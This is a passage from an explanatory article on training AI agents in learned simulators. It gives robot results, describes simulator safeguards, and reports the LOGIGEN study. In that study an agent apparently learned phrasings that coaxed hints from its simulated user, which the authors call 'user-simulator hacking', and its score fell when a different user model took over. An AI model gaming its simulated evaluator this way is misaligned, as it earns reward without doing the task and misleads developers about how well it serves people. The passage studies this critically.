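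A flawed simulator can still be useful. On real robots, with 90 trials per arm, Jiang and colleagues' method raised average success from 51.1% to 80.0% on one arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on another. An earlier method that also trained policies in a learned simulator, but without these safeguards, reached 64.5% and 18.9%.

Other researchers have tried different safeguards. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) trains its simulator on near misses as well as successes, because video simulators handle near misses badly. *HaWMPO* (2026) estimates how badly the simulator hallucinated each part of a run and gives the worst parts less weight in training. *WoVR+* (2026) reports that making the robot's actions too random can worsen the simulator's errors, whereas the Doom experiment added randomness to the simulator's responses.

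### Simulated users

Developers also train software agents with language models that simulate users or tools. *CM2* (2026) calls such simulation the dominant approach for tool-using agents.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) tested whether agents exploit a simulated user. Its agents handled requests such as bookings and returns, and a program rewarded them for making the right changes to a database. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user, at a temperature of either 0.1 or 1.0. The agent trained with the more predictable user, at 0.1, earned higher rewards and improved faster.

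With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, that agent's score on retail tasks stayed high. When GPT-4.1 played the user instead, the score peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained at 1.0 eventually did better with GPT-4.1.

*LOGIGEN* calls this "user-simulator hacking" and suggests that the agent learned phrasings that drew hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. The scores alone can't confirm this explanation, because training on too narrow a range of conversations could produce the same pattern. Both test users were also language models, so it is unknown which agent would serve people better.
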